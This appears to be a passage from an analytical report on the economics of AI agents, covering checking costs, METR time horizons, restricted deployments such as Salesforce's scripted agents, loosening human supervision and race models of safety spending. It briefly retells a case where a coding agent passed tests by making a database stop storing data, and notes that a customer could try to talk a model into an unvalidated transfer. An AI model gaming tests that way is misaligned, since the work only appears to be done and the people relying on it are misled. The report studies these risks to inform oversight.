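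Two other papers support the emphasis on people's time. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, concludes that high performance and a low running cost don't guarantee a positive return, because users also spend time describing the task and checking and revising the result. *READY or Not* (2026) divides the operating cost of a business agent into an agent part and a human part, and treats cost and reliability as properties of the agent together with its rules for human review. According to *Work Agents*, *READY or Not* found that two agents with similar standalone accuracy may need different amounts of human review to meet the same standard. The less accurate agent could even be cheaper if its mistakes are easy to spot.

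*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams that mix developers and agents. Teams with medium- or high-tier agents were cheaper than all-human teams in almost every scenario, while the weakest agents offered no consistent advantage. Capability mattered more than the price per token, because better agents introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision. At realistic project speeds, most of the money still went to developers, who spent 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs when the agents were capable. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about bugs, but like the arithmetic above, they suggest that once an agent does the work, the remaining expense is largely for finding and fixing its mistakes.

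No check catches everything. Let m be the share of failures that a check misses and L the loss each of those causes. With A for the cost of an attempt, K for the cost of a check and λ, as before, for the share of harm priced in, the buyer's cost per success is

(A + K + λ(1 − P)mL) ÷ P

Suppose a missed failure causes a loss of $5,000. An hour-long check misses 10% of failures, and a 15-minute check misses 40%. If the whole loss is counted, each success costs $798 with the long check and $2,118 with the short one. But a buyer who bears only a share λ of the loss pays $298 + $500λ per success with the long check and $118 + $2,000λ with the short one. If that share is below 12%, the buyer will choose the short check, which makes the same agent more dangerous even though its success rate hasn't changed.

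*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice of how deeply to check. Shallow checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require increasingly demanding work, such as recomputing a result independently or consulting an expert. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. In this model, the quality of the output depends on how good the worker is at checking, a skill that made no difference when the worker did the whole task alone. A small difference in that skill can also change which way of working is best, so two firms with the same agent and nearly the same staff might supervise it very differently.

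### Why coding went long-horizon first

Checks are worth much more when they come early enough for the agent to try again. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which fails with probability q, and the agent may retry a failed step r times. If errors are independent and the agent detects all of them, the chance of completing the task is

(1 − q^(r+1))^100

To succeed 95% of the time with no retries, the agent needs 99.95% reliability on every step. With one retry per step it needs 97.7%, and with two it needs 92.0%. An agent that is 97.7% reliable per step would finish about 10% of the tasks without retries. With one retry per step, it would finish 95% and repeat only two or three steps in a typical task.

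The result depends heavily on the two conditions. If the checks miss one error in ten, that 95% drops to about 76%. It also drops to about 76% if the agent detects every error, but one error in ten comes from a misunderstanding that the agent repeats on the second try.

Software meets the conditions unusually well. A program that doesn't compile produces an error message within seconds. Automated tests catch many of the other mistakes, and version control lets the agent undo a bad change. None of this needs a person's time. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has no such test to run after each email, and it can't unsend one that gave too much away. This is probably a large part of why coding was the first trade in which companies sold agents for long unsupervised tasks.

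Cheap checks also helped developers train the agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can verify answers automatically in both fields, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times during training. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly in work that is harder to verify. Agents therefore tend to be both more capable and cheaper to supervise in fields where checks are cheap.

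*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, describes the resulting limit on automation. The cost of automating a task falls as computing capital accumulates, but people can afford to verify the result only if verification costs less than some budget. Slow feedback makes verification harder. A firm may wait years to learn whether an agent chose a good factory site, and until then it has no record of successes. The paper lists better monitoring, audits and training for human checkers as ways to verify more tasks. Liability and insurance can also change the budget.

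### The dispute over computing costs

In the example above, computing was 3% of the human cost. If that share were rising quickly, long-horizon agents would become too expensive to use even as their horizons grew. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this might be happening. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon in human hours.

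Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how an agent's horizon grows as it spends more on computing. Each curve has a point where an hour's worth of human work costs least. At that point, the cost ranged from about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Beyond it, each extra dollar extends the horizon by less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon. Since models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, Ord saw "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use would lag further and further behind METR's headline trend.

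He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, and that METR had based its price estimates for the OpenAI models that looked most expensive on the prices of an older model, o1.

A later reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. For completed tasks near each model's horizon, it compared the cost of the computing with the cost of having a person do the work. Computing cost roughly 3% as much as human labor for leading models in 2026, and that ratio had not risen as horizons lengthened. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the horizon within that cap still doubled about every three months.

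The disagreement comes largely from how Ord calculated hourly costs, which was to divide the cost in METR's chart by the agent's estimated horizon. That cost is a cap on spending per task, and most tasks use much less than the cap. A higher cap lets an agent finish a few very long tasks, which raises its estimated horizon. In effect, Ord's method divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reanalysis estimates that the method overstates hourly costs by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

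Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives a conceptual reason to expect the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's to stay flat as tasks get longer. If an agent uses $3 of computing on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task, its cost has risen eightfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person. Agents become less competitive only if they use more computing per hour of human work. The essay illustrates this with invented data, so it doesn't show whether the ratio is flat for real agents.

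The reanalysis is more convincing on the trend because it uses what agents spent on individual tasks and covers more models. Its 3% figure is less certain, because agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks and the costs are estimates based on token counts and public prices. The ratio also excludes the cost of human checking, the largest item in the $298, because software scores METR's tasks. It is therefore not the full price a business would pay for an agent's work.

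Agents can cost much less per task than people and still produce large bills. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. That would pay an engineer for 24 days at $120 an hour. If the computing cost 3% as much as the equivalent human work, $23,000 would buy about 800 days of that work, and 100 people would have to work full time to spend an hour checking each day's worth. People who use agents on this scale cannot be reading most of the output.

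### Where extra spending stops paying

METR's time horizon is based only on whether an agent passes or fails, and it doesn't set a budget. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person for the same money only below that budget.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs very roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on having agents try to improve a record of about 86 seconds. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated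 the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

An agent with a $3,000 horizon matches a person at an improvement of about 1.2%, and beyond that the person does better. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those quickly and cheaply, but spending more doesn't let it find other kinds. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because both runs find the same improvements.

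METR's result rests on one problem, six runs and a rough estimate of human costs. METR also thought its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubted that a better setup would change the result much. If the pattern holds elsewhere, firms have reason to give an agent a modest budget, stop it once more spending brings little improvement, and pass the problem to a person. METR did not test people and agents working together, which might do better than either alone.

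### Benchmarks and company work

METR's original 2025 analysis found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled about every seven months. The doubling time has recently been closer to four months, and the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities and weaker performance where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

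The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Estimates for individual models can be even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model.

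Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This uncertainty matters far more for work that needs near-certain success than for the cost of an 8-hour task. If the horizon in the earlier example were 2.3 times too long or too short, the Weibull model would put the cost per success between $227 and $466, still well below $960. But to do one-hour tasks with 99% success, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 69 hours under the constant-hazard model and about 1,160 hours under the Weibull model. If its horizon started at 8 hours and doubled every four months, it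 would reach the first figure in about a year and the second in nearly two and a half years.

A larger problem is that the benchmarks may not resemble paid work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can score, and says the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. It also bases its human completion times on people who are new to the problem. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time, so an agent that matches a newcomer may save an experienced employee very little time.

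OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At the costs in the earlier example, each success would cost $188 at the first of those two rates and $595 at the second.

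These figures also roughly test the hazard models. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so under a constant hazard the success rate would fall from 46% to 21%. A Weibull model with k = 0.6 predicts 31%, which is closer to the actual 35%. A curve through both October points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours but an 80% horizon of only about ten minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses that short 80% horizon to criticise the benchmarks. He calculates that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times Google's. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because the tasks have to be scored mechanically. The direction of the gap is credible, since OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap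 is less certain, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of capability, and company tasks may include some that nobody could have completed as described. OpenAI's rates also at least roughly doubled in seven months, so agents are improving quickly on real work too, though from a lower starting point.

People still often intervene in agents' work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Many agents could still be profitable given these results, but mostly those with a person available to intervene.

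### Which designs these costs favour

Computing costs are too low to give buyers much reason to prefer a tool to an agent. Low costs may even favour agents that make several attempts, or that use one model to screen another's work before a person sees it. Suppose a $10 automatic screen in the 8-hour example rejects four-fifths of the failures and none of the successes. The person then checks only 60% of attempts, and the cost per success falls from $298 to about $222. This saving depends on the screening model catching errors that the agent misses.

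The cost of human checking can push either way, depending on how much of it is fixed. A buyer could divide the 8-hour task into four 2-hour pieces and check each before the next begins. With an 8-hour horizon and k = 0.6, each piece succeeds about 74% of the time, and a failure wastes only two hours' work. If each check takes 15 minutes, the finished task costs about $201, so close supervision is the cheaper design. If each takes an hour, because the checker has to work out afresh what the agent was doing, it costs about $688, and a buyer will prefer to let the agent run to the end. The two designs cost the same when a check takes about 24 minutes. Readable reasoning and limited parts can therefore pay for themselves where they make interim checks quick. (This assumes that the task divides neatly, which METR's long tasks deliberately don't.)

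When software checks the work, the cheapest design is a long-horizon agent that tests its work at every step. No person approves the steps, so problems the tests don't cover can go unnoticed. If the agent's code passes every test but contains a security hole, the task counts as completed, and the hole adds nothing to the owner's costs until someone finds it.

When checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, as with legal strategy or choosing a research direction, the agent's advantage mostly disappears for a buyer who insists on proper checks. Such a buyer has good reason to stay with a tool that offers options and evidence, while a buyer who doesn't insist on checks will find the agent very cheap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents competing on price or speed may skip expensive safety checks, and that high assurance could become a luxury good. It proposes mandatory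 checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. In the 8-hour example, a vendor that dropped the hour of checking could cut the cost of an accepted result from $298 to $29, but half of those results would be wrong.

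## What customers do when they want predictability

A buyer who insists on checks wants a predictable agent, one that treats similar requests similarly and fails only within limits the buyer knows about. A developer can make an agent more predictable by fixing the order of its steps, limiting how many it takes before it stops, or requiring a person's approval for anything important. The other way is to use a model dependable enough to need fewer such restrictions.

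Restrictions tend to favour short, supervised designs, because each pause for a person uses up some of the time a long-running agent would save. A more dependable model tends to do the opposite, because it can lead buyers to drop the supervision they already have.

Suppose the retailer's drafting system gets 3% of refunds wrong, each mistake costs the retailer $50, and the clerks catch 80% of them. Having a clerk approve a refund costs 50 cents and prevents an average of $1.20 in losses, so the retailer keeps the clerks. Then a better model cuts the error rate to 1%. Approval now prevents only 40 cents in losses, so the retailer drops it. The number of wrong refunds that go out each month rises from 600 to 1,000, although the model makes a third as many mistakes. The retailer also loses the people who might have noticed a fraud ring.

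### How companies restrict their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how companies build the agents they deploy in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, focusing on the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. These systems covered 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

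Most of the agents had little freedom. Some 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows they had laid out in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with strict automated tests. Other teams let agents read data but not change it, or gave them the same access rights as the employee using them.

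Reliability was the main reason for these limits. When practitioners named their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get unreliable agents into production by restricting what the agents can do and where.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because every survey question was optional. The 68% figure comes from 60 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and this sample came largely from AI events and professional networks. Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of teams depend mainly on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and 52% also used one model to judge another's output. The 74% figure is evidence that human checking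 is common, but not that people do most of the checking.

The study also weakens Branwen's argument that keeping people involved slows an agent down too much. About two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 teams needed real-time answers. A system that prepares paperwork overnight can wait for a person's approval, though a voice agent can't mid-call. When an agent can wait, the pressure to remove people comes more from their wages than from the delay.

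Research prototypes took many more steps than the deployed agents. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams experiment with autonomy and cut it back before release. If so, moving from prototype to product selected for restricted designs. But the prototypes and the deployed agents were different systems, and simpler projects may just have reached production sooner.

The 10-step figure is probably out of date. Many of the teams used models from mid-2025, and if time horizons have doubled every four months since then, they have grown about eightfold in a year. The difficulty of checking the work will probably change more slowly. Coding teams could run tests, but the insurance team learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, not just a stopgap.

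### Why a better model may be less predictable

Teams that rely on a model have to establish that it is dependable. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations who build software-engineering agents, then surveyed 80 others. They found that as code became easier to produce, more of the work shifted to reviewing it and evaluating how agents behave. Teams increasingly defined their evaluations early and used them to guide development.

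They had trouble with those evaluations, though. Sometimes a test became the standard for correct behaviour merely because it existed. Agents also added code faster than developers could understand it. When a provider updated its model, an agent could plan and use its tools differently even though the team had changed nothing, which Lyu and colleagues call the "change nothing, change everything" effect. Pan and colleagues also found in 2025 that some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows.

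A new model can be better on average and still make a buyer's system less predictable for a while. A spending limit written in ordinary code still applies after a model update, so buyers have a reason to restrict even a very capable agent.

The interviews mostly reflect large technology companies, where 15 of the 20 participants worked. The survey gives broader support, with 91% agreement on the overall development process, but it asked people to rate statements the researchers had drawn from the interviews. Respondents may agree with plausible statements they would not have thought of themselves.

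### Salesforce's scripted agents

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, changed Agentforce, its platform for building agents, to meet the demand for predictability. In earlier versions, a language model chose every step. A technical guide from Salesforce describes the problems this caused. The same request could take different routes on different runs, so a workflow that passed its tests might behave differently with real customers. Agents lost track of what a customer had told them and went back to steps the customer had finished. Companies in regulated industries couldn't show that they had followed a required process.

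The new version, generally available since February 2026, includes a language called Agent Script. In it, developers write some instructions as code, which runs the same way every time, and others as prompts in ordinary language, which the model interprets. The guide tells developers to use code by default and to use the model only for conversation and judgement.

Its main example is a bank transfer. The script asks for any missing account details, then checks the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. If everything passes, it sets a variable that makes the transfer function available. Until then, the function is missing from the list of tools the model receives, so a customer can't talk the model into using it. If a prompt just said "never transfer money before validation", the model might not comply.

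Scripts can fail too. According to the guide, the unpredictability returns if developers let the model set the variable. One display setting ends the process early and skips any checks after the model's response. A script also enforces only the rules written into it, so a transfer could pass every check even if a fraudster persuaded the customer to send an affordable sum to the wrong account.

Scripted steps are also cheaper because they don't call the model. The old system called it at least three times for even a simple exchange, and five or more times for a task with several steps. Scripting can lower both the cost C and the harm H in V − C − λH, so a buyer who bears none of the harm may still choose the more restricted design for its lower cost.

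Accounts differ on why Salesforce began relying less on language models. The Information reported that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on them. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that a senior vice president said the company had trusted the models more a year earlier. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan that the change was about control, not lost trust. But Thattai also said that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that 90% consistency isn't acceptable in finance or healthcare. On either account, customers with complex processes wanted more predictability than the models alone could provide.

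Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) argues that language models need fixed business logic around them. Salesforce benefits from this argument because it sells software that supplies that logic. The guide's list of faults in the earlier Agentforce is better evidence, since a company has little reason to invent defects in its own product.

Scripting does not necessarily keep a person involved, because a bank may see no need for an employee to approve a transfer that code has already checked. Salesforce has also moved beyond short tasks. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven prebuilt agents for sales, service, commerce and back-office work. Six were generally available in September, and Salesforce planned to keep the seventh, an outbound sales agent called Hunter, in a pilot until November.

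So the effect of a restriction depends on whether a person or a program enforces it. Requiring human approval favours short runs, but limits in code can make a buyer comfortable with an agent that runs for weeks. Such an agent could be quite safe if the limits cover the actions that could do serious damage, as with the capped refund agent. If they cover only the mistakes the buyer has already seen, the agent may be more dangerous than one that stops for approval every ten steps.

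### How users loosen supervision

Coding shows what happens when users come to trust an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

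Only one turn in a thousand is that long, so the trend applies to the most ambitious uses. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, autonomy could keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

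Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have disliked that setting from the start and only been slow to change it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually comfortable with agents when they began. Not all interruptions are oversight, either. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

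Also, unlike an approval, an interruption usually comes after the agent has begun to act. Monitoring that works well for code, where a programmer can undo a bad edit, could therefore be a poor substitute for approving payments.

Anthropic's staff behaved much as one would expect from the refund example. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

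People were involved in 87% of the actions that customer-built agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, where people find it hardest to approve every step. Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, labeled only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. It also sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true levels of supervision are probably lower.

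Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it earns more when people use agents more. It also recommends that regulators not require human approval of every action, which suits its business. But the evidence on approval fatigue supports the same recommendation, and Anthropic is open about most of the weaknesses in its data. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, many will soon reach the level of experience that was associated with more auto-approval.

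These results and those of Pan and colleagues can both be true because the two studies count different things. Pan and colleagues count systems, so a small internal assistant counts the same as a popular coding agent. Anthropic counts turns, sessions and actions, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. If 90 restricted agents each took 1,000 actions a day and 10 autonomous ones each took 50,000, the autonomous agents would be a tenth of the systems but account for about 85% of the actions. Most companies can therefore be cautious while most of the activity is in loosely supervised systems.

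### What companies say they will allow

Surveys of business leaders suggest that companies can also become more cautious again. The technology news outlet VentureBeat regularly asks companies about changes that AI agents make to live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or were working towards it. In August this fell to 56%, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

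That 56% includes 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were preparing to allow them within a year.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with autonomous agents. If July's group was similar in size, chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point drop between two random samples. But these were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, not random samples. The groups also seem to have differed considerably. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is hard to believe that so many companies adopted them that quickly.

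Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group and 44% of the July group, but this difference can't explain the drop. They were more willing than the other respondents in both months, so a larger share of them should have raised August's figure. Among decision-makers alone, willingness fell from 88% to 61%.

The June result makes a steady trend look less likely. Machine Learning Times reported that two-thirds of respondents that month allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The change from about 67% to 75% to 56% could reflect changing opinions, changing samples or both. Companies in these surveys are divided over human review, but the results are weak evidence that the market has turned against autonomy.

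Opinion has also moved quickly toward giving agents more authority. PYMNTS (2026) reported that nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority, but by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some. Fortune (2025) described a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders in which only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. That survey was sponsored by an automation company and a cloud provider, which both sell products in this market.

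By mid-2026 companies' use of agents had risen sharply over the year, but most organizations still restricted what agents could do alone. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports these findings from a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers, 82% of whom worried about accuracy and security. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. Some companies have evidently given agents freedom before they were satisfied with their controls.

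Leaders also expect the restrictions to loosen. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% thought most of the agents in use would be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Yet 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. Leaders may therefore want people to stay involved without having to approve each step.

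### What a trial can and cannot reveal

Buyers can easily measure everyday reliability. If the retailer checks 1,000 of an agent's refunds and finds 10 mistakes, it can estimate the error rate at 1%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. One clerk could do this in two days. The retailer can run the same test on a rival agent and buy the more accurate one.

It can't do this for rare disasters. In the first example, the autonomous system had a 1-in-100 chance of a $10 million incident each month. The retailer would need about 25 years without an incident to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher than that. The drafting system had one-twentieth of that risk, but its chance of a clean record after three years is 98%, compared with 70% for the autonomous system. A clean record is only 1.4 times as likely with the safer system, so it hardly helps the retailer tell them apart.

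The retailer doesn't have 25 years anyway. The provider may update the model every few months, and Lyu and colleagues found that an update can change how an agent behaves. Fraudsters also adapt, so an agent that was safe against last year's tricks may not be safe against new ones.

A buyer can look for rare failures with artificial tests, but these find only what their designers thought to include. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster by no longer storing any data, and the database still passed the tests. The test data followed a pattern, so the agent's program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what users put into it, and the test conditions didn't resemble real use.

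Failures that get past tests are common. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI systems before release said at least one system had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. The figure leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Many companies nevertheless seem to be reassured by a clean record. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of companies that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July. The increase came mainly from companies that had not yet had a customer-facing failure, while the overall failure rate stayed about the same. A bad experience doesn't necessarily make a company more careful. In the same survey, companies that had suffered from a bad evaluation were the most likely to remove people from the process, perhaps because companies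 that use agents heavily have more failures and also save more by dropping review.

Buyers could learn faster by pooling their records. If 1,000 retailers used the same agent, they would accumulate 300 months of experience in about nine days. At a 1% monthly risk, they would have about ten disasters a month between them, which would be hard to miss. Pooling requires companies to report incidents that may embarrass them, and it works well only if the incidents are independent. If one fraudulent message worked on every copy of the agent, the retailers might have no incidents for years and then hundreds in a weekend.

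A limit on the damage is easier to verify than a low probability of failure. In an afternoon, the retailer can inspect the code that caps payments and try to exceed the cap in a test account. It will then know roughly how much a payment failure can cost, though not how often the agent will go wrong.

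## How racing between developers changes spending on safety

The vendor's engineers had to build and test that payment cap, and they could have spent the time on the next release. AI companies make the same choice on a larger scale when they decide how long to test a new model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Several researchers have modelled how much safety developers will choose in such races.

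### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

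A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose s = 0.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it, since half of all wins end in disaster, so the extra chance is worth 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel, so neither team gains by changing its safety level. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each team is doing the best it can given what the other does, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

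Both teams would prefer full safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. But a team that cuts safety by 0.01 from that level gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005, so each has a reason to cut.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Five teams would choose s = 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team that wins only a fifth of the time loses less by making its wins more dangerous.

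The formula also implies that the race is safer when enmity is lower or μ is higher. A higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. At μ = 2, the two teams in the example would take full precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

Teams that know more about capabilities take more risks in this model. These are the chances of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ = 2 and e = 1:

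| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. The runner-up could then catch up only by taking no precautions, and it gains nothing from a win that is certain to end in disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to overtake it.

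Adding teams to a race can make it less dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, the winner of a larger race is likely to be a team strong enough to win without skipping precautions. With the importance of skill set at μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also lets luck affect who wins. When leads are less decisive, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each team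 relies on the others to be careful.

These teams also choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If each sees immediately when the other stops, development always ends at a limited level. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't get its rival to respond quickly. So although knowing how capable a rival is may encourage a race, seeing that the rival has stopped can help end it.

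### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

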